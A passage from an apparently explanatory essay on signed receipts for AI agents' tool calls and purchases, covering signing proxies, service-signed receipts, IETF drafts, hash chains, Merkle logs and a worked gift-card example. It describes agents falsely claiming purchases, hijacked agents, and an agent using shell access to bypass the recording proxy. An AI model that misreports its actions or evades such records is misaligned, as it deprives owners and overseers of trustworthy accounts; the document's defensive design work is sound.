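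The HMAC also doesn't cover the whole receipt. The paper claims that changing the result count would invalidate a receipt, but its formula includes only the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. If the card's amount were among the extracted facts, someone could change it from 25 dollars to 100 without invalidating the HMAC. A verifier could catch the change by comparing the receipt with the original output, but here that output contains the code.

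Even if a developer fixed all of this, the company that runs the harness would still have the key and could sign a receipt for a purchase that never took place.

### A separate process

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key into a proxy, a separate program between the agent's software and an MCP server. The proxy signs a record of each call with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Before starting the server, the proxy removes the key from the settings the server will inherit, so the server can't sign receipts either.

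The proxy distinguishes calls that succeeded, calls the tool reported as failed, requests the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed. It records a crash as a call that ran but didn't succeed. For a gift card, "unknown" would be more accurate, since the shop may have charged the owner before the crash.

In Maxwell's tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and correctly classified 40 live calls, including 30 with deliberate faults. These results show that the program follows its own rules, but not that it can resist a skilled attacker. The software also checks the model's replies against the receipts. It judged 93.2 percent of a fixed set of 250 replies correctly, but only 76.7 percent of 60 replies from live runs. In the live runs, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 honest replies. Maxwell accepts this many false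 alarms because each one only makes the model try again.

The record is complete only if the agent has no way around the proxy. An agent that can run shell commands could buy a card without leaving a receipt. If the key is in a file, the proxy also has to run under a different user account from the agent, or the agent's code can read the key. The proxy can record only what the server returned, so if the server returns false information, Maxwell notes, the result is a "validly signed false receipt".

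A custodian can copy this separation, but it shouldn't copy the receipt format. Maxwell's receipts contain each call's arguments in readable form and a plain hash of the output. If an agent passed a gift card code to a tool, the code would end up in the log. A thief could also find a short code in a tool's response by checking guesses against the hash.

A custodian's signature is most convincing when it goes against its own interest. By signing that it received a code, the custodian accepts responsibility for that code and can't later deny having had it. The signature is much weaker evidence that the code is the one the shop sent, because a custodian that had swapped the code would sign the same claim.

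### The shop as a witness

Figuera argues that the record should come from a party that was present but independent of the agent, as with a notary. In his system, Sello, that party is the service the agent called. He asks for four properties:

1. The service signs the receipt with its own key, which neither the agent nor the agent's operator has.
2. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it.
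3. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log.
4. The owner finds the receipts with a reference computed from the agent's authorisation token, then decrypts and checks them without help from the operator.

Sello puts the owner's public key inside the authorisation token so that a hijacked agent can't supply a thief's key instead. The token's issuer signs it, so changing the key invalidates the token. A gift card shop could use the same key to encrypt the code itself, so the owner wouldn't need to register a key at every shop.

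On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A receipt without its log proof is 467 bytes. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The timings exclude network delay because he simulated the log on the same machine, but a service can answer the agent before publishing the receipt.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none has all four properties. He underrates at least one of them. His table lists Signet as lacking a signature from the service, although he writes elsewhere in the paper that Signet's MCP servers sign their responses with their own keys. His overall conclusion still holds because Signet has no public log.

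He acknowledges Sello's limits. An agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts, so its owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. A service can collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. It can also sign the same event again as if it had happened twice, and Sello treats the receipts as duplicates only if they match in every important field, including the time to the second.

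Services have little reason to take part, which is the most immediate limit, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that laws could require receipts, that payment systems could refuse to settle without them, or that customers could pay more to services that provide them. A gift card shop has a more direct reason, because a signed delivery record helps it answer a customer who falsely claims that no code arrived. The same record also helps a customer prove that the shop sold a code that didn't work, so shops that deliver good codes and receive many false refund claims have the most to gain.

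### Drafts and standards

Several people have proposed common formats for agent receipts in Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the publisher of many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft expires after at most six months, and under its standard notice, it should be cited only as "work in progress". An individual draft is not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

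Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, compares her individual draft with seven overlapping drafts. One of them, by Emirdag (2026), expires on 15 October 2026. A company that builds on one of these formats may see it change or lapse within months.

The formats also link receipts in slightly different ways, which makes them incompatible. Sahu hashes the previous receipt exactly as the signer wrote it. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, rewrites the receipt according to the JSON canonicalization rules before hashing it. Software written for one format would usually report a broken link in the other, even if nobody had changed the receipts.

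The better drafts state what a receipt does not show. Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, states that a receipt is not a claim that the recorded inputs were true or complete, or that a later system did its part. Farley warns against taking a record that an action was permitted as evidence that it was carried out. In his format, for example, a record that a purchase of 99.50 dollars is within an agent's budget would be the same if the purchase had failed.

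The IETF does have a new standard for public logs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe services that register signed statements about products, mainly software. Their document is a Proposed Standard and represents the consensus of the IETF community. According to IETF (2026) meeting slides from July, a related standard for the logs' proofs came out on 30 June. (In these standards, a "receipt" is the log's proof that it has registered a statement. A custodian's receipt would be the statement.)

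Neither standard defines what an agent's receipt should contain. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to hold a session on auditing agents. The request was still marked "Proposed" when she last updated it in May.

### Chains of receipts

An owner with many purchases also needs to know whether any receipts have gone missing. A hash chain helps by including in each receipt a digest of the one before it:

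previousᵢ = SHA-256(receiptᵢ₋₁)

Suppose receipt 310 records a 100-dollar card and someone changes the amount to 50. The custodian's signature on the receipt no longer verifies, and the receipt's digest no longer matches the value in receipt 311. Deleting receipt 310 or moving it within the chain also breaks a link.

Both Sahu and Farley include the signature when they compute the digest. If the custodian later signs the same contents again with a new key, the digest changes, so nobody can replace the old receipt with the new one without detection.

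The custodian can still defeat these protections by rewriting receipt 310, then recomputing and signing every receipt after it. The new chain will be internally consistent, so the owner can detect the change only by comparing it with an earlier copy. An app on the owner's phone can keep that copy, or just the latest receipt, which is enough because its digest depends on every earlier receipt.

The chain also doesn't show where it should end. If the custodian deletes receipts 311 and 312, everything up to 310 still verifies. Farley points out that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. His remedy is a signed statement of the number of receipts and the last digest, kept where the operator can't delete it. The phone works for this too.

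A chain of receipts cannot reveal an event that the custodian never recorded, or correct a false entry. If the first receipt describes an invented purchase, the later ones show only that nobody has altered that receipt. The times in the receipts are equally weak evidence, because the custodian reads them from its own clock and can enter any time.

### Public logs

A chain is slow to check if it contains receipts for many owners, because the verifier has to follow every link. Public logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that Halevi and colleagues used for proving ownership of a file. For four receipts *R*₁ to *R*₄, with H as the hash function, the log computes

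*L*ᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ *R*ᵢ)

*N*₁₂ = H(0x01 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂)

*N*₃₄ = H(0x01 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)

root = H(0x01 ‖ *N*₁₂ ‖ *N*₃₄)

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a receipt. To prove that *R*₃ is in the log, the operator supplies *L*₄ and *N*₁₂. The verifier hashes *R*₃, combines that hash with those two values and compares the result with the root. In a log of a million receipts, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

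The operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing a new root only after checking that it extends the last root they signed. The owner rejects any root without enough witness signatures.

A log also gives evidence of time that doesn't depend on the signer. A thief who steals a service's signing key can sign false receipts with old dates. Sello ignores those dates and accepts a receipt only if the log added it before the key was revoked. False receipts that reach the log before then still pass.

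A log can prove that every receipt it returns to the owner is in the log and still omit others. Figuera gives the example of a log that holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, each with a valid proof. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log or use several independent logs. A future log might also sign a statement that its search results are complete.

For purchases, the owner can also do a simpler check by matching payments to receipts. A 25-dollar payment on a bank statement or a public blockchain should have a receipt, and neither the custodian nor the shop writes those payment records. If a receipt is missing, the owner can ask why. This check wouldn't catch an account that the agent opened for free.

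A custodian that uses a public log can keep its customers' purchases private by publishing only a digest of each receipt. The receipt contains an unpredictable commitment, so an outsider can't work out the order number or amount by guessing.

### A complete receipt for the gift card

The receipt below is an illustrative composite, and no product or draft defines this exact format. Its names and values are invented, and the long ones are shortened.

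```json
{
  "body": {
    "number": "312",
    "purchase_ref": "r7Vd...Qm2k",
    "issuer": "shop.example",
    "order_id": "ord_58213",
    "product": "Amazon gift card",
    "amount": "25.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "commitment": "hmac-sha256:5e0b...a7c4",
    "handle": "sec_q81vn4",
    "custodian": "custodian.example",
    "captured_at": "2026-10-05T14:05:09Z",
    "previous": "sha256:c41d...09fe"
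  },
  "custodian_signature": "83fa...1d0e",
  "issuer_countersignature": "b62c...774a"
}
```

The shop makes the commitment and sends it to the custodian with the code and nonce. The custodian checks that the commitment matches them, fills in the body, signs it and returns it to the shop. The shop compares the body with its own records and adds a countersignature, a second signature on the same contents. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the caller can add a signature to the record of a tool call.

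Each party puts a different tag in front of the body before signing, such as `custody-v1` for the custodian and `delivery-v1` for the shop, so that nobody can pass off one signature as the other. The shop can't check the handle or the previous digest, so by signing it vouches only for the order, product, amount, commitment and approximate time.

The `purchase_ref` is a random value that the owner's app creates when the owner approves the purchase. It keeps a custodian from buying one card for two customers and showing both the same receipt, because the custodian needs a separate countersignature for each customer and an honest shop signs only one body per order.

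The receipt can include `sec_q81vn4` because it is a bound handle. If it were a bearer handle, the custodian would have to replace it with a separate identifier.

The shop may take a while to countersign, and the custodian shouldn't have to stop issuing receipts in the meantime. The `previous` digest therefore covers the preceding body and the custodian's signature, but not the countersignature. As a result, the chain doesn't show whether someone has removed a countersignature, so the owner's app should keep its own copy.

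### Checking it step by step

The custodian sends the receipt directly to the owner's app, which can do the first four steps on the day of purchase:

1. Find the public keys of the custodian and the shop in the app's own settings, never in the receipt.
2. Rewrite the body in canonical form, add each signer's tag, and verify both signatures.
3. Compare the purchase reference, product and amount with what the owner approved, and the amount with the payment record.
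4. Check that the number follows the last receipt on the phone and that `previous` matches that receipt's digest.
5. When the custodian releases the code a month later, recompute the commitment from the code and the nonce.

The source of the keys in step 1 matters because anyone can make a key pair, put the public key in a false receipt and sign it with the private key. Farley considers such a signature worse than none, since it looks like evidence. He also counts a second signature as independent only if it comes from a party the first signer doesn't control. If one company runs both the shop and the custodian, their two signatures are worth no more than one.

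An auditor can repeat the first four steps without seeing the code, given the owner's approval, the payment record and the previous receipt.

### Three ways to cheat

Suppose the agent claims to have bought a card but never did. It can copy the receipt's format, but it has neither private key, so step 2 fails. It could show the owner a genuine receipt from an earlier purchase, but the purchase reference and number would be wrong. The agent also can't hide a real purchase made through the custodian by not reporting it, because the app gets the receipt anyway.

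A custodian that wants to keep the card can return a different code a month later. If it swaps the codes after signing, step 5 exposes the swap. If it swaps them before signing and commits to a code it has already spent, its signature is valid and the code it returns will match the commitment. But the commitment in the body differs from the one the shop computed, so the shop refuses to countersign. The custodian might blame the missing countersignature on a slow shop, so the app should mark such a receipt as unconfirmed and, after a few hours, ask the shop directly.

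If the shop doesn't sign, the early swap can succeed, but a notary's proof of what the shop sent over its TLS connection can replace the countersignature. For a single 25-dollar card, many owners would reasonably settle for the custodian's signature and a payment record. The countersignature matters more as the custodian handles more money, because a dishonest custodian could make early swaps on many cards before any customer discovered a spent code.

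The third cheat is the hardest to catch, because a shop that delivers a spent code passes all five steps. The order is real, both signatures are valid, and the code matches the commitment. The receipt does prove that the shop sent exactly this code, so the shop can't accuse the custodian of swapping it. But the receipt would be the same if the custodian had spent a good code and then returned it unchanged.

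The redemption time can help distinguish the two cases, if Amazon will disclose it. If someone redeemed the card before `captured_at`, the custodian didn't have the code yet, and the owner can hold the shop responsible. If someone redeemed it later, the custodian is a suspect, along with anyone else who had a copy, including the shop.

A custodian that spent the code therefore has a reason to record a `captured_at` later than the real time. A public log can't expose this, because it shows only that the receipt existed by a certain time. The shop can expose it because it knows when it delivered the code, and it should refuse to countersign if the custodian's time is much later. A balance check right after delivery would further narrow down when the code was spent, provided the owner doesn't have to rely on the custodian for the result.

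If the shop and the custodian collude, they can agree on any code and any time, and both signatures will verify. The owner then has to rely on records that neither of them controls, such as the payment record and Amazon's record of who redeemed the card.
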